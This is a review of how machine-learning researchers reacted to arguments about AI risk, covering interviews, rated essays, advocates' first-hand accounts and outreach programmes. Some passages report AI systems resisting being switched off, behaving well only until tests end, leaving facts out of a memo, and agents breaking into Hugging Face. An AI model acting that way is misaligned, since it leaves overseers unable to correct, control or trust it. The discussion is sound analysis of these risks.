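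The 73 people who expected advanced AI disagreed widely about when it would arrive. Thirty-two per cent said within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years, 18% later still, and 28% gave a very wide range, with some giving more than one answer. Only about 23 of the 97 interviewees named a date within 50 years, whereas the median date in that year's AI Impacts survey was 2060. The wording may explain part of the gap, because people may name a later date when asked when something will happen than when asked for the date by which it has a 50% chance of happening.

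Nine of the 30 people who said that advanced AI would never come also gave a date for it. In the four cases the analysts checked, the person gave the date later in the conversation, which suggests that these four softened their view while talking.

Of the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who called the alignment argument valid, 30 had never heard the term. Roughly half of those who didn't know it accepted the argument once it was explained, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who did. This fits the weak correlation Field found between familiarity and concern.

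### Why researchers disagreed

Among people who thought advanced AI would never come, the most common reason was that they couldn't see it emerging from current progress. The neuroscientist expected it one day but also doubted current methods. They said AI was improving exponentially, but that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", meaning that growth that is about to level off looks at first like growth that will continue.

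This is correct, so a few years of fast progress can't settle the question either way. The neuroscientist also thought general AI would need many huge technological improvements, and was reluctant to give a more specific estimate than over 50 years away. Progress since then has weakened doubts about current methods more than any other objection in the interviews.

Several objections to the alignment argument relied on the idea that trial and error would be enough. Some interviewees expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, and others expected tests to catch faults before release. Gates (2022), in a talk at Stanford that June, accepted that people have so far fixed their technologies by trial and error, but warned that a capable system might resist being switched off.

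People who reject the argument for instrumental convergence can therefore consistently trust tests, but those who accept it have to explain why a system that leaves awkward facts out of a memo would not also behave well only until the tests were over.

The two most common objections to instrumental convergence were that designers would choose an objective that doesn't give the AI an incentive to avoid being switched off, and that people or other AI systems would monitor it. The neuroscientist said the danger was "very dependent on the objective function", and found it "pretty ridiculous" that anyone would tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit rather than happiness. But an AI told to maximise happiness would still have the incentive, because it can't make people happy once it is off. The change of objective might reduce the harm, since people would have less reason to want the AI off.

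The neuroscientist then almost conceded the point by adding that very simple objectives have "pathological consequences" in large, complex systems. Someone labelling this answer could reasonably have chosen valid, invalid or both.

Other interviewees pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Humanity has survived companies and governments that often fail to do what the public wants, so they thought misaligned AI might be no worse. The same comparison made David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto who let his name be published, more worried. According to Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud*, he thought governments and social movements were "already pretty much as dangerous as they need to be" to ruin civilisation permanently. He believed that incompetence had limited the damage so far and that AI would make it easier to control people.

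Some people replied that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Gates invited this objection by saying that systems would fail to do "exactly" what their designers intended. An employee who slightly misunderstands an instruction rarely causes a disaster. The disagreement is about whether small errors stay small in a very powerful system. The argument from optimisation implies that they don't, but it assumes a system that maximises without limit, and a critic can doubt that anyone will build one.

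Seventeen interviewees said that misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 said that other large-scale risks were more dangerous. The neuroscientist, for example, considered climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war "much more likely" to make society collapse. More interviewees could have held these views, because the standard questions didn't cover them. The views don't contradict either argument, and they fit the results of the University College London survey.

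### Agreement without a change of work

Fifty-five people answered some version of the question of whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three already worked on it. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or better incentives. Those who weren't interested said they had other priorities and skills, were not at the forefront of the relevant research, or would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

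Interviewees who agreed with the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested in working on alignment as those who did not. Of the 37 who had called the argument valid and whose answer about their own work was clear, 12 were interested or already working on it (32%), as were four of the 13 who had not called it valid (31%). However, Gates often skipped the question with people who rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them, so these 13 were probably unusually receptive sceptics. The second figure would probably have been lower if Gates had asked everyone.

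Expecting advanced AI seems to have been closer to a precondition for interest, since all 16 people who were interested or already involved had said it would come.

The neuroscientist "completely" agreed with the alignment argument and thought that people who understand these algorithms have "in some sense a duty" to stand up to such problems. But they did not think their own field contributed to the danger, and they would work on the problem only if they came to feel that it did or saw strong evidence that general AI was close. Until then, they said, "I have my own interests and priorities". Duvenaud was far more worried and expected expensive AI to rival people in some intellectual work within five or ten years, yet he too had motives that an argument about catastrophe doesn't address. He called his choice of research area "almost a lifestyle issue" and liked developing elegant ideas with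 a few colleagues.

The request for examples from existing systems was easier to meet, and by February 2026 Bengio was citing some. Nobody has reported whether the researchers who set that condition in 2022 changed their work as a result.

### The emails of July 2022

On 29 July 2022, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees to ask for permission to publish their transcripts. The other 11 had already agreed, so Gates did not contact them again. Gates also asked the 86 whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Both yes-or-no questions appear in *Predicting Researcher Interest in AI Alignment*.

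Of the 97 interviewees, 82 replied to the follow-up. Forty-two of them (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported a new action. If the other 15 had all answered no to both questions, the shares would be 43% and 12%. Non-response to the follow-up is therefore a minor problem compared with the low response to the original invitation.

The phrase "lasting effect" is harder to interpret because it covers becoming more worried, becoming more sceptical and just thinking about the subject more often. Of the 47 respondents who had called the alignment argument valid during the interview, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect, compared with 21 of the other 35 (60%). Some of those 35 may have accepted the argument later, but others may just have enjoyed an unusual conversation. Of the 19 people who had said at the end of the interview that it had not changed their minds, seven later reported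 a lasting effect.

A "new action" could mean anything from reading a paper to choosing a new thesis topic. None of the 12 people who took one had said during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment, which Gates called strange in *Predicting Researcher Interest in AI Alignment*. This result could easily be due to chance. Eleven of the 13 interested people answered the follow-up, and if they had been as likely to act as everyone else, the probability of all 11 answering no would have been about one in six.

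Gates had no control group, which is a serious weakness because several striking AI systems appeared in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up. They included Google's language model PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and Gato, a DeepMind system that could play video games, chat and control a robot arm. During those two months, users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their forecast for a weak form of general AI much closer, to 2030. Researchers whose views shifted that spring had other reasons to change their minds, but might still have given the interview some of the credit. They were also replying to their interviewer, which may have encouraged them to say yes out of politeness.

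Field's later reading experiment, which did have a comparison group, found no clear effect, though an hour of conversation may work better than five minutes of reading. People may also remember being influenced when measuring their views before and after would have shown little change.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) likens itself to Gates's project, but its 17 interviews were with AI safety experts about the field's overall strategy. It can't show whether the academics Gates spoke to, or others like them, would find the arguments more convincing now.

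### Which written arguments researchers liked

Gates also tested written and recorded versions of the arguments with Collin Burns, and published the results in December 2022 as *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* About 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2021, went through the same eight essays and talks, which took roughly three and a half hours. They rated each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it and agreed with it, and for how informative it was.

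The favourite was a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley. Gates's own talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, who studied language models at New York University, came next. An essay by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* were in the middle. A talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and an essay on deep learning by Ajeya Cotra, who worked for a foundation that funds AI safety research, ranked lower. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI systems came last.

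The sample was too small for the exact order to mean much. When people rated how much they liked each item, Steinhardt's series averaged 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The participants disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted empirical evidence and more material from AI researchers. Gates and Burns noted that the works by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were popular among effective altruists, and concluded that machine-learning researchers need material written by their peers.

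The ratings may have a less encouraging explanation. As one reader of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out, the two least popular works may also have been the most direct about existential risk. Researchers may have preferred Steinhardt and Bowman partly because they asked readers to accept less. Prestige could also have mattered, since participants could see who had written or presented each item, and one item was a talk by Gates, who helped run the study. Everyone also went through the items in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk before Cotra's essay and Schulman's essay last, so earlier items could have affected the ratings of later ones.

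Gates later worked with Lukas Trötzmüller on an online guide based mainly on objections from the interviews. Readers who disagree with an argument choose their objection from a list and get a reply to it. Trötzmüller (2023), in *AI Safety Arguments*, wrote that he and Gates were unsure whether this was a good way to reach people. Readers have only a few objections to choose from and then get a long text arguing against their view, which might make some more resistant.

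Gates and Burns did not measure whether any of the eight items changed people's beliefs. A researcher can like and agree with an essay because it repeats what they already thought.

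## First-hand accounts of conversations with academics

Gates worked from a script and published transcripts, but most arguments about AI risk happen over drinks, at conferences or on mailing lists, and the people most likely to write them up are those who care how they turned out. Marius Hobbhahn and David Krueger, who both wanted to persuade their listeners, have written about such arguments at length. Hobbhahn was a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, when he described his conversations in October 2022. Krueger, now a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, published a series of blog posts in 2026 about arguing with other AI researchers since 2013.

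### Hobbhahn's poster

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) estimated that he had 100 to 200 conversations. The figure is rough because it includes talks and group meetings as well as long discussions and short chats. Most of the people were PhD students, and only a handful were professors. He spoke to his own lab and to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. He and Nikos Bosse also presented a poster called "AI safety introduction - questions welcome" at two events, one with about 150 doctoral students and one with about 200.

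Most people were more open than he had expected. They agreed that there was a problem, asked him to clarify it and often wanted to know how they could help. Some dismissed him straight away. But anyone who thought the subject was nonsense could walk past the poster, so the people he talked to were probably more receptive than attendees in general.

Hobbhahn thought most academics would agree that AI safety is a relevant problem after a half-decent explanation. Gates had received a less favorable response earlier that year, but Hobbhahn was asking academics only to agree that the problem is relevant, which is easier than accepting the whole alignment argument.

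His listeners worried much more about deliberate harm, such as a government using AI to build a surveillance state, than about unintended harm. They tended to see AI as a tool that would do what it was told, a view Field later found among sceptical experts. Most of the arguments about unintended harm were new to them and sounded far-fetched. After some discussion they usually granted that the idea was less crazy than it had seemed, though this is a small concession to make in a friendly conversation.

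Some of the people Hobbhahn talked to thought "AI safety" meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. He blamed his own side for explaining itself badly. He could clear up the confusion in a few minutes of conversation, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. A survey that leaves the term undefined may therefore count people as supporting AI safety in his sense when they have never heard of it.

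First-hand accounts are most reliable on misunderstandings like these. Hobbhahn had no motive to invent them, and he heard them before he had a chance to change anyone's mind. He also found that AI safety researchers in his community sometimes reinvented work on making models robust and on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), subjects academics had already written a great deal about. This finding was unflattering to his community, so he had no motive to invent it either.

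### Agreement, careers and the passage of time

Even people who agreed with Hobbhahn that AI safety was a really big problem, and knew they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. They often cared most about whether they could combine AI safety with an academic career. A PhD student needs publications to get a postdoc position, and they knew that few academics worked on AI safety and that others often saw it as too abstract or not serious. Many preferred to describe their existing topic as safety research rather than change it, and Hobbhahn admitted that he had once done the same.

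Others describe a different fear, that colleagues would think badly of anyone who raised the subject. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared talking about it would hurt their careers. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, Bengio says that many people were worried but kept quiet for fear of being judged. This explanation helps both men's case, since it implies that more researchers agreed with them than said so.

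The career fear in Hobbhahn's account is easier to believe. The people he wanted to work on AI safety gave it as their reason for not doing so. Some may have used it as a polite excuse, but universities do hire in the way they described.

By 2022 Hobbhahn found these conversations much more fruitful than three years earlier. He acknowledged that he might have become better at explaining, that people might trust him more now that he was a PhD student, and that he might have lowered his standards. He had also become known in parts of Europe as "the AI safety guy", so curious people came to him. All of this could have made academics look more open even if they hadn't changed. He thought academics had also become more open, because of better explanations, advocates with academic standing and more capable AI. The growing support for safety research in the AI Impacts surveys is better evidence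 for this than his own conversations.

In a later comment on his own post, Hobbhahn wrote that he had talked to few academics in the past year but to more and more lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. People now seemed "much more receptive", though he didn't make clear whether he was comparing them with academics or with the past. He attributed this to how frightening it sounds that someone is building an entity smarter than people without knowing how to control it. But he guessed that fewer than one in ten spread the message or meaningfully changed what they did, which was still more than he had anticipated.

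### Starting with something other than extinction

Hobbhahn based his advice on what had gone badly in his conversations. When he opened with extinction, people took him less seriously, and he thought some suspected him of wanting attention. He could sympathise, because he is sceptical himself when someone says that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation, since he can't think how they would.

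He did better when he started with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what happens inside a neural network. Often he only had to ask people to think about how good GPT-3 was, how fast such models were improving, and what could go wrong in ten years if nobody understood them.

He also stopped trying to convert people, because that can feel to the listener like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. He got a better response when he explained why some researchers work on AI safety than when he argued that the listener should. Suggesting a project close to the person's existing work also helped. For example, someone who trained systems by giving them rewards could study how to design those rewards, and someone who worked on neural networks could study how to interpret them. PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously, so he sent papers instead, and preprints were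 good enough.

Gates and Burns reached similar conclusions from their ratings of essays and talks, but neither they nor Hobbhahn measured whether the technical approach changes more minds.

In response to the advice in Hobbhahn's post, one reader suggested telling academics to give up their 20-year career plans because the world might not last until 2040. Hobbhahn answered that most people would think you were crazy. Another reader noticed that Hobbhahn's own poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes from AI more powerful than people, and asked whether that counted as alarmism. Hobbhahn explained that many of his conversations did reach the topic of extinction, but only after half an hour or so.

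A third reader warned that if advocates avoid talking about extinction, people will go on thinking that AI safety is about self-driving cars. They may also agree to something much smaller than the speaker has in mind. For example, a researcher can accept that neural networks are hard to interpret and start a project on interpreting them without ever considering whether AI could kill anyone.

Hobbhahn's rule may not apply outside machine learning either. Another academic had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, mostly behavioural and biological scientists. This academic agreed with almost everything Hobbhahn said but chose topics to suit the listener's politics. Colleagues on the left responded to algorithmic bias and unemployment, and libertarians to censorship and military misuse. Conservatives were often receptive to talk of extinction, perhaps because they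 tend to see civilisation as fragile. The academic also liked to open with films such as *Ex Machina* instead of dismissing them as silly.

### Krueger in Montreal

In late 2012, an online course taught by Hinton persuaded Krueger that advanced AI might be a couple of decades away rather than a century. The next year he moved to Montreal for a master's degree, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. He thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have considered the matter. He found a few who looked forward to being replaced, but most hadn't really thought about the matter.

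The subject first came up over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and that what came next was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. By Hobbhahn's standards this was a very poor opening, so Krueger's colleagues may have been reacting to his wording as much as to the idea.

A longer argument followed the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the fears the book had raised. He then sent the interview to his research group's mailing list, along with an article that Krueger describes as critical of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter. Bengio had signed that letter himself, an example of how little could be inferred from a signature about someone's views on extinction.

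Krueger replied to the list that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He quoted a passage on instrumental convergence from the research document that accompanied the letter and pointed out that nobody yet knew how to design a workable off-switch for an intelligent system. The thread had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

Krueger remembers Bengio blaming science fiction for fears about advanced AI, and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. He also remembers that almost everyone he talked to mocked him or called him crazy. But the other 34 replies came from people other than Krueger and Bengio, so at least some of his colleagues found the question worth arguing about.

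In the email that started the thread, which Krueger reproduces, he told the group that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". This is more hopeful than his memory of the period, though he may have tried to sound more hopeful than he felt. He also misremembered when Russell first spoke out. In the first part of the series he suggested that Russell had done so only after *Superintelligence* appeared, but he corrected this in the second part because Russell had raised the subject at a conference in 2013. A change of mood is harder to date than a public event, so he could probably be wrong about that by a year or two as well.

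Bengio confirms the outline of the story. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he recalls that Krueger was very concerned about these questions as a student, but that he "didn't really pay too much attention" because the danger seemed so far away. Bengio did pay some attention, since he wrote eleven emails and gave a radio interview, so he may be remembering how little the argument affected him.

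### Polite indifference

Krueger says that by about 2016, people mostly responded politely instead of mocking him. He would tell strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and start describing their own work on computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried too, they said not really, and that they mostly thought about their own research. He felt as if they took him for a member of a cult and wanted to change the subject before he could explain his beliefs. Russell's reputation didn't help much, because deep-learning researchers saw Russell as representing an older kind of AI.

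An attendee with an interest in controlling superintelligent AI wrote notes on a June 2016 conference hosted by the White House and Carnegie Mellon University. According to the notes, most people there did not consider controlling such AI a serious issue. The audience was amused when Horvitz brought up superintelligence. People listened respectfully to Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, but nobody asked him about his talk in the panel that followed.

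Some of the politeness came earlier than Krueger suggests. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, described a symposium that she and others from the Future of Life Institute had helped organise that month at NIPS (now NeurIPS). Ng repeated his joke about overpopulation there, with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars. But he also said that someone should be working on long-term safety, even if it wasn't his cup of tea. Krueger sums up Ng's position in this period as "You're wasting your time", which is harsher than what Krakovna heard.

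Krueger says that Bengio soon came to regard the concern as valid and to think it good that a few people worked on it, but saw more pressing problems. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, describes his own attitude before 2023 in much the same way. (He also denies there that he ever told the BBC he felt "lost" over his life's work, as a headline had claimed.)

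After the 2017 conference, Krakovna (2018) wrote in *Deep Safety* that long-term safety seemed to be "slowly going mainstream". David Abel, who attended mainly for other topics, also had the impression that safety research was starting to mix with the rest of machine learning.

Advocates have repeatedly felt that academic opinion was turning. Krueger described the field as becoming reputable in his email to Bengio's group, wondered around 2016 whether it was going mainstream, and noticed a "sea change" in 2021 and 2022. All of these impressions could be right if the change was gradual, but people who have waited years for a turning point are also likely to think they see one more than once.

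### Alignment without extinction

According to Krueger, alignment became popular from 2020 because large language models made it a practical problem, since a model could often do more than its users managed to get it to do. About half a dozen times at every AI conference he went to, students told him that they wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time. This reminded him of the early days of deep learning. He heard the students' side, though, and students whose professors approved had less to complain about. Hobbhahn also found the few professors he met more dismissive than the students.

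Krueger writes that within a few years the default attitude was that of course there is an alignment problem, but it isn't an existential risk. The 2023 AI Impacts survey makes this believable, because a small majority rated Russell's problem as very important and a small majority also attributed concerns about future risks mostly to misunderstanding.

Krueger's account also supports the third reader's objection to Hobbhahn's advice. Krueger thinks AI safety entered the mainstream in a "sanitized" version that left out the risk of extinction, and that most researchers who took up alignment at this time did not seriously engage with that risk.

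Krueger says that in 2021 and 2022, AI professors and others who had been in the field at least as long as he had began to approach him with serious concerns about human extinction and ask what to do. Researchers still tended to drop hints first, he said, to see how the other person would react. He felt that "the heart had gone out of the haters and skeptics", and that by then people disagreed only about how large the risk was, how soon it would arrive and how to respond.

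His writing from the time was less triumphant. That April, Krueger (2023) asked in *Facing AI extinction* why many AI researchers dismissed the risk. In an interview that autumn, Bengio guessed that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from about 0.1% to maybe 5%. He laughed as he gave these figures, so they should be read as a rough guess, but he also said that a majority still felt uncomfortable about the question. By 2022 Krueger was a professor known for working on this problem, so worried colleagues had a reason to seek him out that others lacked.

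He also has a cause to promote. He says he initiated the extinction statement of May 2023. He was the founding chief executive of Evitable, a non-profit that wants society to confront the risks of AI, when he set out his views on how societies should respond to it in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026). A story in which experts ridicule a student and later agree with him is useful to such an organisation. He announced a final part of the series, about the statement and the years since, but had apparently not published it by September 2026.

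### Sceptics on the same years

Ng sees the same decade as a series of waves of fear. In *Existential Risk?*, he recalls that Musk, Gates and Hawking warned about AI when deep learning was taking off, and he likens such warnings to older panics about elevators and recorded sound. He concedes that the latest wave is more intense and has "buy-in from prominent scientists". He and Krueger therefore agree that concern has spread from celebrities into the field, but disagree about whether the scientists are right.

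In The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng says that talk of extinction is scaring young people away from AI, whereas Hobbhahn met young people who were scared to work on AI safety. Both could be happening, since a teenager choosing a subject and a PhD student looking for a postdoc have different things to fear.

In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun still called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", and said that stories of doom were harming teenagers' mental health.

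Carlini, a former sceptic, describes what he was thinking at the time, which neither Hobbhahn nor Krueger could observe in the people they spoke to. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, he remembers representing Google in a 2019 discussion of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because he wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no harm, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, since the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone and the people who worried about its successors had a point. He was working in industry, but many academics probably made the same mistake of judging the argument by the model that existed at the time.

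Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University who once worked under Bengio, gave an almost opposite account of the field to Krueger's in 2023. In VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges ‘hero scientist’ narrative*, he called the people behind the warnings loud but "still a fringe group", in society and even more so in machine learning. He respected Hinton and Bengio but objected to treating them as "hero scientists", because progress in AI had always come from thousands of people. He also thought that talk of extinction was crowding out discussion of the good and harm AI was already doing.

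Cho doesn't usually tell people what he thinks about AI risk, because he knows he is only one person and could easily be wrong about the future. He has never signed a petition about it, and thinks it would be ridiculous to write a letter saying that rogue AI is impossible. With students and junior researchers, he prefers to talk about projects with small but tangible benefits, such as designing drugs. An advocate who met him at a conference might easily conclude that another sceptic had stopped arguing.

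## Reports from outreach programmes and student groups

After interviewing 97 AI researchers in 2022, Vael Gates founded Arkose, a non-profit that held one-to-one calls with experienced machine-learning researchers to help them get involved in AI safety. Organised efforts to bring people into AI safety research are called field-building. CAIS, the centre that published the 2023 extinction statement, does this through workshops, competitions and social events for researchers, and students at dozens of universities run reading groups for one another.

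Organisers of outreach programmes and student groups can count things that Hobbhahn and Krueger had to estimate, such as how many people applied, kept attending, found the programme useful or later took a job in AI safety. They less often ask participants for their views on the risk, and they learn nothing from people who ignore their invitations.

### Who took a call from Arkose

Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. They included PhD students, postdocs, professors and people in industry, and Arkose's headline figures combine all of these groups. According to Arkose's closing announcement, calls averaged 37 minutes and 96% of people had only one. During the calls, Arkose introduced the catastrophic risks of AI, suggested safety research close to the person's own field and pointed out suitable jobs and funding.

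Stressing that AI safety was a legitimate field often helped with academics. Arkose told a potential supporter that its callers would mention that researchers could publish this work at top conferences and get funding for it, and would often tell professors about open grants. Hobbhahn had found that many people who agreed with him still worried about their careers, and Arkose's pitch addressed that worry.

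Arkose found 179 of the 311 by emailing researchers with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, after filtering the list for those most likely to benefit. It wrote to between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. The others were referred or applied directly, and generally knew more about AI safety. Arkose judged that 46% of the people it reached by email had known nothing about AI safety before the call, and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. It was looking for newcomers, so these figures probably overstate how unfamiliar researchers in the field were with AI safety.

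In an earlier funding appeal, Arkose reported that the response rate had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook took over from Gates in mid-2024. One explanation it gave was that Brook worked on British time, which left fewer convenient hours for Americans. The other was that Arkose had first contacted the researchers it thought most likely to be interested and was now contacting those it thought less likely. If the second explanation was the main one, willing researchers become scarce fairly quickly.

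Gates's interviews had left open how much people's reactions depended on Gates personally, but another caller, Brook, evidently got much the same response. Of the 38 people who gave feedback after a call with Brook, 76% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, compared with 79% for Gates.

### What the 78% measures

By the time Arkose closed, 78% of those who gave feedback said their first call had accelerated their involvement. This figure is a prediction, because people filled in the form immediately after a friendly conversation, and a 2024 update describes the question as how much they thought the call *would* change their involvement.

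Most respondents predicted a small change. The same Arkose update breaks down the first 86 replies, from 161 calls. About 53 people expected to get involved up to three months sooner, 12 expected to do so three to twelve months sooner, and three reported a significant change of direction. The other 18 reported no acceleration. It is unclear what "up to three months sooner" means for a professor who had never planned to work on AI safety.

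Only about half the participants returned the form. In an appeal from May 2025, Arkose put the share at 52%, of whom 79% reported an acceleration. If r is the share who reply, p the share of them who report an effect, and q the share of the others who would have reported one, then the share among everyone who had a call is rp + (1 − r)q. With r = 0.52 and p = 0.79, the result depends heavily on q:

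| Assumption about the 48% who did not reply | Share of everyone who had a call |
|---|---|
| None would have reported an effect | 41% |
| They were half as likely to report one | 60% |
| They were just as likely to report one | 79% |
| All would have reported one | 89% |

The true figure is probably below 79%, because people who liked the call had more reason to fill in a form about it. Fewer people expected larger effects. Fifteen expected to gain more than three months or to change direction, which was 17% of those who had replied by then. If nobody else expected the same, they were only 9% of everyone who had had a call.

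The people who never answered Arkose's emails matter even more. If Arkose emailed 10,000 researchers, about 230 would respond. If all of them had a call and behaved like Arkose's other participants, about 120 would return the form and 93 would report an acceleration, which is just under 1% of those emailed. Even if everyone who skipped the form had also benefited, the share would be only about 2%.

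The other 9,770 didn't necessarily reject the argument, since many would ignore any email from a stranger. Arkose's figures show that some researchers are willing to get involved, and that it's possible to find them by cold email and help them with a single call. The figures provide almost no evidence about how a typical academic would react to the same explanation.

### Six months after a call

Arkose also sent people a form six months after their call. At the time of its funding appeal, it had held 223 calls and received 12 completed forms. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Many of the calls were too recent for a six-month follow-up, so the response rate was higher than 12 in 223. But 12 replies are too few to estimate how often a call changed someone's work.

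There is slightly more evidence that Arkose's introductions to AI safety experts helped. Of 14 people who gave feedback on an introduction, nine had spoken to the expert, and all nine called the connection valuable or extremely valuable. When a reader of the closing announcement asked about career changes and publications, Arkose shared a chart of answers to the six-month form but withheld individual cases for privacy reasons.

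Arkose closed because it couldn't raise enough money, so its closure is better evidence of funders' views than of how academics responded. It had estimated that a year of calls would cost $300,000, or about $1,000 per call, and several funders had told it that it was close to meeting their standards. Funders rarely explained why they turned it down, but Arkose guessed that they might be afraid that poor outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety.

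### Student groups and courses

Some student groups had the same fear about professors. Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's AI safety group in 2022, wrote that to protect its reputation the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" and concentrate on students. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) quotes his plan and reports that such groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in a year and a half. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded many of their leaders and paid some undergraduates as much as $80,000 a year. The groups' growth therefore partly reflects the money available, and it reveals little about the professors they chose not to approach.

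Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024 to support people entering AI safety, was working with a network of about 50 university groups worldwide by the time it was hiring its third employee. In July 2026, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative counted groups at 37 of the top 100 American universities in *Help us launch AI safety university groups*. It said that having to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, is one thing that deters students from founding a group.

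Kairos reported in its 2026 funding announcement that the number of student organisers it supports had risen from 15 per semester to over 100. Some of this increase may reflect organisers changing funder rather than new interest, since Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Open Philanthropy was handing its funding of student organisers over to Kairos.

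Courses have grown too. BlueDot Impact, which began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022. In 2023 it expanded into AI governance and biosecurity and trained 900 people, and in 2024 it trained 3,500. SPAR, a Kairos research programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says more of the applications now seem weak, although the number of strong ones has also risen. Many applicants said they became interested because of recent events, such as the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos or the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

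Applications mostly measure curiosity, and many people lose interest. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reported that over 230 people applied to the student groups' first large introductory course and about 130 enrolled, but only about 60 were still attending by the time of the update. Participant numbers can understate interest, because places are limited. Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* reported that Yale's group admitted 25 students to its course after receiving far more applications.

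University groups seem to matter to people who end up in the field. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a 2023 survey of people who were working in AI safety or considered promising. When asked to list the four most important influences on their careers, 25% named a university group. But the survey did not include students who attended a group and left unconvinced, so it can't show how often a group changes someone's mind.

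Founders of an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia set a goal of getting at least 15 people to take the risk from advanced AI more seriously within two years. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, they admit that they had defined their goals too loosely to measure success. They counted about 50 participants and more than 150 members of their online chat, but could not tell how many people took the risk more seriously.

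### Two years at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative received more than 160 applications for its introductory technical course in 2024–25, according to its report *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. It received 238 in 2025–26, though some people may have applied twice. Only 26 of the 238 came from PhD students, and most came from undergraduates or master's students. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues call the second year an outlier because more than 15 members found AI safety roles.

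The clearest change was among professors. In the first of the two reports, the organisers said they had long struggled to find research mentors, partly because "no professors were actively interested in the topic". A role-playing exercise about the future of AI was one of the few things that attracted senior faculty, but they thought the scenario was ridiculous. A year later, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative had met individually with about eight more professors. At least six faculty members had verbally agreed to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of computing had approved the idea.

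This is better evidence of change than most outreach reports provide, because the same group described the same university in both years. But the organisers chose whom to approach, and a verbal promise to join a centre commits a professor to very little. The organisers had also become better known and more practised between the two years. In 2026 they still complained that too few faculty members worked on AI safety to supervise students who had finished the course.

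### Before and after a talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a rare direct measurement of beliefs before and after outreach. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens to cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper, so Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

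About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. The largest shift was among the 15 respondents who had heard only a little about the arguments. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

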